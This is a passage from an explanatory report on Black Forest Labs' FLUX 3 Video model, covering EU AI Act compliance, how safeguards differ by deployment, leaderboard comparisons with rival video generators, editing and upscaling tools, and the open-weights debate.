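| Ban on AI systems that produce NCII or child abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |

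Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. A broadcaster that shows a deepfake therefore has to label it, but someone who makes one privately is not a deployer. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive notice.

Black Forest Labs signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess it positively.

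The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes came into force on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Since August, Black Forest Labs' usage policy had prohibited EU customers from using its models to build systems that generate such deepfakes.

The duties on copyright and training data come from a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Developers of these models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from training, and must publish a summary of the training data. Black Forest Labs has published a summary for FLUX 3, but it does not name most of the data's suppliers.

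The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must carry out adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and describe them in the model's technical documentation. Black Forest Labs hasn't disclosed how much computation FLUX 3's training took, so outsiders can't tell whether these rules apply. The Act doesn't require the company to publish detailed test results such as Cinder's. However, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

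### When customers run the model themselves

Black Forest Labs applies the filters and signed records described above on its own servers. In July the company planned to offer FLUX 3 Video through "private weight access" as well as the API, and to release open weights for a broader model, FLUX 3 Dev. Customers who run the weights on their own machines take over much of the safety work.

Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require customers using its Dev models to filter content or review the output for unlawful material before distributing it, and to follow the law on labelling. Customers can't use Black Forest Labs' certificate to sign Content Credentials, so they need their own. These terms don't cover FLUX 3 Video, which would need a separate agreement.

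| Safeguard | Hosted API | Commercially licensed Dev weights | Freely downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data and safety fine-tuning | Built into the model | Built in, but further training may weaken it | Built in, but further training may weaken it |
| Content filters | Run by Black Forest Labs and the developer | Customer must filter or review output | Depends on the user and the licence |
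| Content Credentials | Signed by Black Forest Labs | Customer needs its own certificate | User needs their own certificate |
| Response to misuse | Company can block the account | Company can end the licence and demand deletion | Company can't recall every copy |

The safeguards inside the model therefore matter most when anyone can download it, but they are also the ones a customer can change by training the model further. In December, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offered companies FLUX weights to fine-tune on their own data. Fine-tuning is useful for matching a brand's visual style, but it can also weaken what the model learned in safety training. Black Forest Labs acknowledged in February that Cinder's FLUX.2 evaluation could not directly measure resistance to such changes, although the company expected its safeguards to make harmful modifications harder.

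## July to December 2026: how FLUX 3 Video compares with rival models

Developers and ranking sites have no agreed automatic measure of video quality, so they mostly ask people which of two clips they prefer. FLUX 3 Video came first in Black Forest Labs' own tests. On independent leaderboards, it was roughly level with the leaders at making clips from text but behind them at animating images. FLUX 3 Max, an October 2026 version, closed that gap.

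### How votes become Elo scores

A voter watches two clips that different models generated from the same prompt and picks the better one. Voters don't know which model made which clip, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote. According to the video software company invideo, Happy Horse reached first place in April 2026 while its developer, Alibaba, was still anonymous.

Leaderboards turn thousands of these votes into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. If one model scores d points more than another, voters should prefer its clip in this share of comparisons:

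expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 16 points gives a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−16/400)), or about 52%. By the same formula, a lead of 139 points gives about 69%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 139 | 69% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model can therefore be 16 points ahead in first place and still lose 48 of every 100 comparisons with the runner-up.

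The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model would change none of its predictions, so each leaderboard has to choose a reference point for its scale. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, gave Seedance 2.0 a score of 1,191 on its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* on 24 August and 1,121 on its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* two months later. The score fell because the company had changed the model it fixed at 1,000 points from Seedance 1.5 Pro, an older model, to Kling 3.0 Pro. Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro barely changed, from 119 points in August to 121 in October.

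Model rankings can differ between sites because each site has its own prompts and voters. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that in spring 2026, Seedance 2.0 narrowly led Happy Horse 1.0 on Arena, where members of the public vote, but Happy Horse led three of the four video categories on Artificial Analysis.

A single score per model is also a simplification. If voters prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons and B to C in 60%, the formula implies that they prefer A to C in 69%. Real votes may not fit this pattern, since C might lose to B but still beat A because it has much better sound than A.

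### Black Forest Labs' own tests

For its July announcement, Black Forest Labs generated ten-second 720p clips with sound from text and had people compare them with clips from eight rival models. The company published the share of comparisons that FLUX 3 won. The last column converts each share into an Elo lead using the formula above.

| Rival | FLUX 3 preferred | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|
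| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | 449 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | 210 |
| Grok Imagine Video | Up to 69% | Up to 139 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 60% | 70 |
| Happy Horse v1 | 59% | 63 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 57% | 49 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 14 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | 14 |

The wins over Luma and Runway are too large to be chance unless the test was tiny, but FLUX 3 may only have tied with Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash, against which it scored 52%. A test needs about 2,400 comparisons to distinguish 52% from an even split with 95% confidence, whereas about 200 are enough for 57%. The company published no sample size.

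The company called these results preliminary because "the model and the harness around it" were still in development. The harness is the software around the model, and here it probably includes the step that rewrites prompts. The announcement doesn't say who wrote the test prompts or whether the rival models also received rewritten ones. The words "up to" before the Grok figure suggest that the company had more than one result and gave the best.

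Black Forest Labs tested the released version again in August. This time it ran an "all-vs-all" comparison, in which raters also compare the rivals with each other, and calculated Elo scores. FLUX 3 Video scored 1,135 in text-to-video, which Black Forest Labs described as a "solid margin" over the other models. In image-to-video it scored 1,051, according to The Decoder. The two scores come from separate rankings, so they can't be compared with each other.

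The August post is inconsistent about image-to-video. It first states that raters preferred FLUX 3 for both tasks, then that FLUX 3 "ties Seedance 2.0" when it starts from an image. Its text also describes the method in less detail than the July announcement did. It mentions "human raters" and an internal evaluation, but not the number of raters, prompts or votes, or the clip length.

That tie was with Seedance 2.0, the only version of Seedance that Black Forest Labs' post mentions. ByteDance had released the newer Seedance 2.5 in July, days before FLUX 3 Video became generally available.

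### Public votes on Arena

FLUX 3 Video reportedly entered Arena's text-to-video ranking in second place in August. Daily News' *Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Video Model Ranks #2 on Text-to-Video Arena*, a machine-written summary, lists its score as 1,496 points, 16 behind Gemini Omni Flash. Visitors could use the model for free on Arena for a while after the launch.

By 7 September, Black Forest Labs was fourth on Arena, with 1,494 points from 1,290 votes. Its score had hardly changed, but new models had arrived. That day's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings, reported that Alibaba's new Wan 3.0 had debuted in the top three. Google had two entries above FLUX 3, and the one with only 1,777 votes was probably Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, which came out in August.

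FLUX 3 ranked fourth, but its score had a margin of error of 17 points in either direction, and Arena gave its possible rank as anywhere from first to seventh. ByteDance's two best entries were 12 and 15 points behind, in sixth and seventh place. FLUX 3 was clearly ahead of Alibaba's Happy Horse (1,427 points) and MiniMax (1,462).

Early scores on Arena also tend to change. Agentpedia recorded a "preliminary" score of 1,527 for Gemini Omni Flash on 10 June, based on 2,649 votes. The August report on FLUX 3 implies that Gemini's score had fallen to 1,512. FLUX 3's September score was based on about half as many votes as Gemini's June score.

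Arena's result still weakens Black Forest Labs' August claim that FLUX 3 had a solid margin over Gemini Omni Flash in text-to-video, because FLUX 3 was slightly behind it on Arena. Both results could be right only if Arena's voters wanted something different from the company's raters.

### Image-to-video on Artificial Analysis

On 24 August, Artificial Analysis did not yet list FLUX 3 in its ranking of image-to-video models with sound. FLUX 3 joined within about a month, and on 26 October it was eighth, with 1,086 points (95% interval 1,070 to 1,102) from 4,170 samples. Three of the seven models above it had joined during the previous 30 days, so without them it would have been fifth.

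Artificial Analysis ranked FLUX 3 eighth outright, with no overlap with the ranks above or below, so it was not statistically tied with the leaders. Seedance 2.0 had 1,121 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with FLUX 3. This modest lead contradicts the tie in the company's August test.

The next table compares the July test results with the win rates that the formula gives for the two independent rankings. The Arena column uses each maker's highest-scoring entry on 7 September, which may not be the version used in the company's test.

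| Rival | Company test, text-to-video, July | Arena, text-to-video, September | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | 93% | 84% | Not listed |
| Runway | 77% | 83% | Not listed |
| Grok Imagine Video | Up to 69% | 50% | 53% (version 1.5) |
| Kling | 60% | 83% | 62% |
| Happy Horse | 59% (v1), 57% (1.1) | 60% | 56% (1.0), 54% (1.1) |
| Seedance | 52% (2.0) | 52% | 45% (2.0) |
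| Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | 47% | 43% (version 1.1) |

The July test holds up well for a company's comparison of its own product. Its results for Happy Horse and Seedance almost match Arena's. The Grok figure looks too favourable next to Arena's 50%, but that 50% comes from a recent entry with 1,195 votes. Arena also lists an older Grok model with 159,930 votes and 1,343 points, against which FLUX 3 should win about 70% of the time. Black Forest Labs probably tested that older model.

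Kling is the exception, because it did much better in the company's test than on Arena. It also does worse on Arena against Seedance, whose expected share of wins against Kling is 82% there and 67% on Artificial Analysis, so the difference has little to do with FLUX 3. Arena's best Kling entry may be an older model, or Arena's voters may like Kling's style less.

In image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, FLUX 3 did slightly better against Kling than in Black Forest Labs' July test, but worse against Grok, Happy Horse, Seedance and Gemini. The July test measured a different task, text-to-video. The model may be worse at animating a given picture, where it has to preserve the composition, than at generating a scene from text.

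### Why the rankings disagree

Sound has a large effect on the rankings. In June, Seedance 2.0 and Happy Horse 1.0 were tied at 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. In the silent ranking, Happy Horse led by 1,357 to 1,273, which corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons. Voters evidently preferred Happy Horse's visuals, but Seedance's sound made up for the difference. Rankings with sound are the fairer test of FLUX 3, because a silent ranking would ignore much of what Black Forest Labs built into it.

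The voters differ too. In January 2026, people generated clips and voted on a Discord server for the *Text-to-Video Arena* run by LMArena (now Arena). Such voters tend to try whatever interests them and vote on clips made from their own ideas. For its scores with sound, Artificial Analysis uses only private evaluators it has vetted and prompts it has chosen. Neither group is obviously the right one, because a film editor and someone making jokes for friends may want different things from the same model.

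Black Forest Labs ran its July test at 720p, so raters didn't see any upscaled Full HD clips, and the results didn't reflect any advantage a rival might have from generating 1080p directly. Artificial Analysis also tested FLUX 3 Max at 720p, but compared it with a 1080p version of Kling 3.0.

One name can also cover several versions of a model. Black Forest Labs' API offers only the latest version of FLUX 3 Video, so clips a leaderboard collected in August may come from a different version than those from October. Daily News described the model that entered Arena in second place as updated.

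Some rankings also penalise models for refusing a prompt. In October, the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE gave a model zero for any prompt where content filters, length limits or rules about real people stopped it from producing a clip. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reported that this lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and PixVerse V6. Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63 out of 100 and came third among the Chinese models, behind MiniMax H3 (71.46) and Wan 3.0 (66.63). On Artificial Analysis, where people compare finished clips, Seedance 2.5 was slightly ahead of Wan 3.0 and practically level with MiniMax H3.

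SuperCLUE's rule suits a studio that needs a clip from every prompt, but a viewer who only wants to know which model makes the best-looking video would prefer the other method. The models 快科技 listed did not include FLUX 3, so its filters have not been tested this way.

### FLUX 3 Max

Artificial Analysis added FLUX 3 Max in October. On 26 October it was second in image-to-video, with 1,138 points, plus or minus 15, from 5,054 samples. It was 52 points above the base model, so voters should prefer its clip to the base model's about 57% of the time. The margins of error are far too small to explain that difference.

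The top of the ranking was extremely close:

| Place | Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | 1,124 to 1,156 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | 1,123 to 1,153 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | 1,121 to 1,155 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | 1,115 to 1,149 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | 1,111 to 1,143 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | 1,108 to 1,142 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 1,103 to 1,139 |
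| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1,086 | 1,070 to 1,102 |

The top seven models are within 19 points of each other, so the leader should beat the seventh model in only 53% of comparisons. FLUX 3 Max placed second, but Artificial Analysis gave it a possible rank between first and sixth. Its exact position is therefore less informative than its entry into the leading group, which the base model had not reached.

FLUX 3 Max ranked fourth for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis in October. A breakdown by skill showed it doing best in physics and less well in camera control (following instructions such as a slow pan to the left) and human anatomy (such as hands with the right number of fingers and limbs that bend the right way). In July, Black Forest Labs had called the model "particularly strong" at facial expressions. That claim is compatible with the weaker anatomy result, since a model may render expressions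 well and hands badly.

The physics result measures what looks right to voters, who can miss many physical errors. It is still useful to people who make videos, because their audiences judge the same way.

### Tests in practice

Three days after FLUX 3 Video's release, Ferdinand Terme (2026), in *Seedance 2.5 vs Flux 3 vs Omni Flash*, reported on how many attempts it took to get a clip and whether the models followed a detailed script, which a vote on one clip doesn't show. Terme runs Pletor, which sells access to all the models compared, and the Pletor team kept notes while using them in production work. Terme didn't publish the number of prompts or clips, so the verdicts are an experienced user's impressions.

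Terme found that FLUX 3 produced the most cinematic look of the group with the least effort on the prompt. Its keyframes also made it the best choice when a shot had to reach an exact composition.

Its main weakness was following detailed instructions. Terme called the model "more erratic with precise prompts" and found that it tended to change details, especially lines of dialogue. Terme recommended that users "direct it with frames, not with scripts". The model's natural pronunciation in 13 languages is less useful when it changes the scripted line. The service's automatic prompt rewriting could be causing these changes, although it is supposed to preserve the user's explicit choices.

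Seedance 2.5 had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Terme gave it a script with exact times for each event and asked for the same story at 30, 20, 12 and 8 seconds. It produced four complete versions, condensing the story to fit each length instead of cutting it off. An advertiser could use one script for both a television spot and a short social media clip. FLUX 3 Video is limited to 20 seconds. Terme preferred Seedance 2.5 for anything with dialogue or a plot.

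But Seedance 2.5 often rejected reference images that contained people, even harmless ones. Terme kept using Seedance 2.0 for work based on photographs of faces and for video at 1080p and up to 4K, which version 2.5 can't generate. Seedance 2.5 also costs about twice as much as the base FLUX 3 for a minute of 1080p video on Artificial Analysis' list.

Gemini Omni Flash was the fastest and cheapest model in Terme's comparison, but its clips couldn't exceed ten seconds. Terme recommended it for trying out many ideas. The close leaderboard scores don't reflect these differences, which may matter more to a buyer than a lead of 10 or 20 points. Buyers have good reason to choose FLUX 3 Video for a storyboard of finished frames and a different model for a page of dialogue.

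### Standings at the start of December

The 16 November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh in Arena's video ranking for the week of 9 to 15 November. Wan 3.0, which had entered in the top three ten weeks earlier, was eighth. FLUX 3 Video had been level with Wan 3.0 in September, so it may have slipped too, or it may have stayed in the top five.

In Artificial Analysis's October image-to-video rankings, FLUX 3 Max was in a group of seven models with no clear leader, and the base model was just below them. An open-weights model was in the top three of a November ranking based on Artificial Analysis scores, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). It was probably MiniMax H3, which users can download. By then, clips of 15 to 30 seconds with sound had become normal, so FLUX 3's 20-second limit no longer stood out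 as it had in July.

These standings were several weeks old by early December, and Artificial Analysis was about to replace its image-to-video test with one that uses new prompts and more models.

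## August to December 2026: later versions, editing tools and open weights

Black Forest Labs titled its August post "FLUX 3 Video, Part 1: Generation" but appears not to have published a Part 2 by early December. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's posts updated on 4 December, doesn't include one. The company released some of the promised features separately.

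In the post, Black Forest Labs promised finer control, video generation from combined references, FLUX 3 Image, and the open-weights model FLUX 3 Dev. The release notes from the same day added video editing to the list.

| Promised on 4 August | Status in early December |
|---|---|
| Video editing | Available since September as a separate tool |
| Generation from combined image, video and audio references | Not available |
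| Finer control over FLUX 3 Video | Partly available |
| FLUX 3 Image | Available since 1 October |
| FLUX 3 Dev, with open weights | Not available |

Black Forest Labs calls generation from references Omni Reference. The company's release notes up to late November don't announce it, but they are incomplete, since they don't announce the editing tool either. The company's documentation from early November is better evidence of what was available, and it lists only text, keyframes and continuation as starting points. Scenario's *FLUX.3 Video: The Essentials* (2026), a reseller's guide updated on 4 December, doesn't list a reference mode.

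This is a significant gap, since Black Forest Labs described in July how references help keep characters consistent in sequences of several minutes. Users still have to build such sequences from keyframes and continuations.

Smaller improvements in control include 2K and 4K output, which FLUX 3 Video has offered since 10 September, and a switch for grounding on fal. fal says grounding helps produce plausible physics, materials and scale, and suggests turning it off for surreal scenes. fal doesn't mention web searches in this explanation, so "real-time grounding" may rely less on current information than the name implies.

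### Editing an existing clip

The editing tool, FLUX Video Edit, came out on 10 September, according to OpenRouter's *Black Forest Labs* (2026), a listing on a marketplace for AI models. The user uploads a clip and writes one instruction, such as "Replace the mackerel with lobsters." The tool returns a clip with the same length, framing, camera movement and timing, and keeps the original sound unless the user asks to change it.

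Users can give instructions to remove an object, move the scene to another place, rewrite a sign or turn live footage into a watercolour. They can also give a speaker new words, or the same words in another language, with matching lip movements. The new line has to fit the time of the old one, which makes some translations awkward, as two seconds has room for only about five words at normal speaking speed. The same function can put false words into genuine footage of a real person, which the company's policy bans.

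Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Video Edit* sets these limits:

- The clip can be up to 15 seconds long, and the tool rejects longer ones instead of trimming them.
- The output is at most 720p, so a 1920 × 1088 example came back at 1248 × 704.
- The tool doesn't accept reference images, or masks that mark which area to change.

An edit costs $0.03 per second of video, or $0.30 for ten seconds, compared with $1.70 for a new HD clip of that length. An edit takes about 50 seconds. The company labels this version "fast", so a slower and better one may follow. In the company's own tests, Wan 3 and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 scored higher, and Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 scored lower, though all four cost more.

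Editing can change more of a clip than the instruction asks for, although Black Forest Labs promises that everything else "stays exactly as shot". The output always has 24 frames per second, so ten seconds of footage shot at 30 frames per second go from 300 frames to 240, and larger videos lose pixels. The company also recommends making large changes in several passes to keep more fine detail, which implies that some detail changes.

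The tool doesn't accept images as input, which limits its use in advertising, one of the purposes the company suggests. A user can ask it to replace a green bottle with a red one, but can't supply a photograph of the client's bottle. An exact match would depend on how well words can describe the label.

### The separate upscaler

Black Forest Labs released FLUX Video Upscale on 20 August. It multiplies a clip's width and height by 1.5 to 3 and keeps the sound. It accepts clips from any source, up to 20 seconds long and 50 MB in size, with resolutions from 480p to 2560 × 1440. FLUX 3 Video already uses the same upscaler to produce its Full HD clips.

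The tool has two modes, Precise and Creative. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Video Upscale*, Precise uses four rounds of noise removal and costs $0.07 per megapixel per second of output, while Creative uses eight and costs $0.10. Creative invents more detail, which suits water, grass and crowds, but it can change a face or a product. It is the default, so anyone enlarging footage of a real person has to select Precise.

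Both modes generate the frames anew, although Black Forest Labs describes Precise as preserving the source exactly. If a number plate is unreadable in the original, an upscaler can only guess the characters, so a sharp plate in the enlarged clip is not evidence of what the camera recorded.

For clips from FLUX 3 Video, the upscaler competes with the model's own higher resolutions. The table compares the cost of a ten-second 16:9 clip made from text, using the published rates:

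| Final size | Ordered directly | HD clip plus Precise | HD clip plus Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HD | $2.90 | $3.05 | $3.63 |
| 2K | $4.00 | $4.11 | $5.14 |
| 4K | $8.00 | $7.11 | $9.43 |

Generating a clip directly at its final resolution is slightly cheaper up to 2K, but enlarging an HD clip with Precise saves about 11% at 4K. Users can also check the HD clip before paying to enlarge it, although draft mode provides a cheaper preview.

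### FLUX 3 Max

The largest change in quality came from the reseller fal, which released FLUX 3 Max on 19 October. fal made it by post-training FLUX 3 (training the finished model further). It reached second place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking, where the original was eighth. The public can't download FLUX 3's video weights, so fal must have received them under a private arrangement.

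Post-training for quality often uses either a small set of carefully chosen clips or human preferences. To train on preferences, the model makes several clips from one prompt, people or a scoring network rank them, and the model is adjusted to make clips like the highest-ranked ones more often. fal hasn't disclosed which data or method it used for Max.

Scenario's guide lists three functions for Max: text-to-video, image-to-video and keyframes. Like the original, Max makes clips of 5 to 20 seconds at 720p or 1080p with sound. It can't continue an existing clip and has no draft mode. fal charges for each use, and the price depends on the clip's length and resolution.

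Max adds a setting for how much the service plans and expands the prompt. The default is high, but Scenario recommends low for prompts that are already detailed. Terme found that the original model tended to change scripted details, and the low setting may help with this. Max also lets users set the seed so they can repeat a generation.

### How developers make video generators faster

A ten-second clip from Max can take about 12 seconds, so generating it takes hardly longer than watching it. Runware's listed time for one draft from the original model was 2 minutes 36 seconds. The time a generator needs is roughly:

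time = steps × predictions per step × time per prediction + fixed time

A step is one round of noise removal. The fixed time covers work such as processing the prompt and decoding the finished tokens. A model that takes 50 steps with guidance makes two predictions per step, or 100 in total, while a version that takes four steps with one prediction each makes four.

Simply skipping steps gives blurry results, because the early predictions are averages over many possible videos. Distillation solves this by training a student model on the results of a slower teacher. The teacher's small steps turn a given set of random numbers into one particular video, so the student has a definite target instead of an average.

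In one version of the method, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, then becomes the teacher for the next student. Four rounds reduce 64 steps to 32, 16, 8 and then 4. Errors can build up, and the output may lose fine detail or variety.

Black Forest Labs' small image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, shows the effect on real hardware. The base version takes 50 steps with guidance, or 100 predictions, while the distilled version takes 16 steps without it, or about a sixth as many predictions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that the time per image on Nvidia's GB300, a data-centre chip, fell only by a factor of about three, from 1.7 to 0.55 seconds. The fixed time probably accounts for part of the difference, and a large chip can also calculate the two predictions in each guided step at the same time.

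Developers can also shorten each prediction. If they store each parameter in one byte instead of two, the chip has to move half as much data. Several chips can also share the work on one clip, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

fal hasn't explained which of these techniques made Max fast. It gave a little more detail about H3 Max, its earlier version of MiniMax H3. There, fal's researchers post-trained the model and a separate team optimised the software that runs it. The result was a five-second video in under three seconds and 35 times the throughput of MiniMax's own service. Throughput is the number of clips a service can make in a given time, which is different from how long one customer waits.

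The same distinction applies to the advertised claim that FLUX 3 Max is 22 times as fast as Seedance 2.5. If the figure compares waiting times for ten-second clips, Seedance would need 12 × 22 = 264 seconds, or almost four and a half minutes. Outsiders can use Seedance 2.5 only as an online service, so the waiting time they measure also depends on ByteDance's choice of chips and perhaps on a queue. The comparison helps customers choose between the services, but it doesn't show that FLUX 3 Max needs 22 times less computation.

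### FLUX 3 Image and FLUX 3.1 Image

While fal improved the video model, much of Black Forest Labs' visible work went into still images. On 1 October it released FLUX 3 Image, which accepts up to ten reference images, produces output of up to 4K and lets users draw boxes to fix where each object goes. It improved the model's editing three weeks later. On 3 December it released FLUX 3.1 Image, which makes a one-megapixel picture in about three seconds for as little as $0.015, less than a third of its predecessor's price. Black Forest Labs reports that the new version rose 14 places in an independent ranking, so FLUX 3 Image can't have ranked higher than 15th. FLUX 3.1 Image also accepts masks, unlike the video editor. The company has not announced a FLUX 3.1 Video.

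### Open weights

By early December, Black Forest Labs had not released open weights for FLUX 3's video generation. The last step in its July plan was "open-weight access to a multimodal backbone", the model it calls FLUX 3 Dev. VentureBeat reported at the time that Dev would cover video, sound, images and actions and would appear later in 2026. At the end of November, fal still said the release was planned. Black Forest Labs has not announced a licence for Dev.

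The company has released the weights of two more specialised models. One is FLUX 3 Action, the robot model from September, which is not a general video generator. The other is FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters and followed on 15 October. That release fulfilled a separate promise. Two weeks earlier, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) had reported that open weights would arrive within weeks.

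Klein's licence may indicate what to expect for Dev. It allows research, non-commercial use, and free commercial use by individuals and companies with annual revenue under $5 million. Larger companies have to buy a licence or use the API. The licence for FLUX.2 Dev is stricter. It allows commercial use of the pictures the model generates, but companies of any size need a separate agreement to deploy the model commercially.

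Other developers have already released weights for their video models, including LTX-2.5 from the Israeli company Lightricks and HunyuanVideo-1.5 from Tencent. LTX-2.5's predecessor, LTX-2, had 19 billion parameters and generated picture and sound together, so open models had native audio months before FLUX 3 Video appeared. The least favorable comparison for Black Forest Labs is with MiniMax H3. Users can download it, and it was level with FLUX 3 Max at the top of the October image-to-video ranking, so a developer evidently doesn't have to keep its weights private to compete on quality.

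### The case for and against releasing them

Black Forest Labs makes much of the case for releasing open weights in its Klein announcement, where it cites organisations that must keep their data on their own machines and the lower cost of adapting a small model. A film studio could likewise use open video weights without uploading unreleased footage to someone else's server.

The usual way to adapt such a model is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the about 16.8 million in W. A studio can therefore train the model on a character or a drawing style with far less memory than full training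 needs. With Klein, users train the addition on the base version and can then load it into the faster distilled version.

Open weights also help researchers. Chen and colleagues could test a loss modelled on Self-Flow's in HunyuanVideo-1.5 because Tencent had released the weights. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs and its partners can run such a test on FLUX 3 Video, or examine its features to check what it has learned about physics.

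FLUX 3 Dev is less certain to run well on a home computer. Klein's parameters take up 11.2 GB at two bytes each and 5.6 GB at one byte, and a compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. Black Forest Labs hasn't disclosed the size of FLUX 3 Video. FLUX-mimic's FLUX 3 component needs only one consumer graphics card, but it doesn't have to produce a finished clip.

The Internet Watch Foundation made the most forceful case against release in a 2023 report on AI-generated abuse images, warning that offenders could download everything they needed and then make unlimited images offline, with no chance of detection. Filters on a company's servers don't affect offline use, so Black Forest Labs relies on safeguards inside the model. It says that Cinder found substantially fewer vulnerabilities in Klein than in other popular open models. That result is relative and covers still images,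 so a video model would need its own tests, including for speech.

The other reason to hold back is revenue, because an open model can compete with the company's own API. Around New Year 2026, fal released a faster version of FLUX.2 Dev that *New Year's AI surprise* described as ten times cheaper. The licence was non-commercial, so other companies needed permission or fal's API to use it in production. Under a fully permissive licence, any hosting company could have sold the cheaper version without paying Black Forest Labs.

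A restricted release can still bring in revenue, as the earlier Dev models did. Sacra's business analysis, *Black Forest Labs builds creative OS*, notes that customers can train Dev weights on their own data before they start paying. A licence does less to address the concern about misuse, since someone who makes illegal material is unlikely to respect its terms.

### Licensing weights to customers

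Companies can pay for private access to model weights instead of waiting for an open release. Black Forest Labs planned to offer this access for both FLUX 3 Video and FLUX 3 Image, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*. FLUX 3 Max is probably the best-known product of such an arrangement.

The company's December offer of weights for fine-tuning also includes help from its engineers. Black Forest Labs had just published an example from fashion. With Graswald AI, which makes pictures of clothes worn by artificial models, it adapted FLUX 3 Image to preserve logos, weaves and stitching. The companies reported that evaluators preferred the result to leading image models in 69% of blind comparisons, but didn't give the number of comparisons. Black Forest Labs is also building a platform where customers can adapt models themselves.

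FLUX already reaches much of its audience through large software companies. Adobe, Canva and Meta build on the models, as does Microsoft, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). On Envato, a marketplace for creative material, FLUX had generated more than 51 million images by June, roughly a quarter of the site's total. These companies use FLUX for images, and Black Forest Labs has not published comparable figures for FLUX 3 Video.
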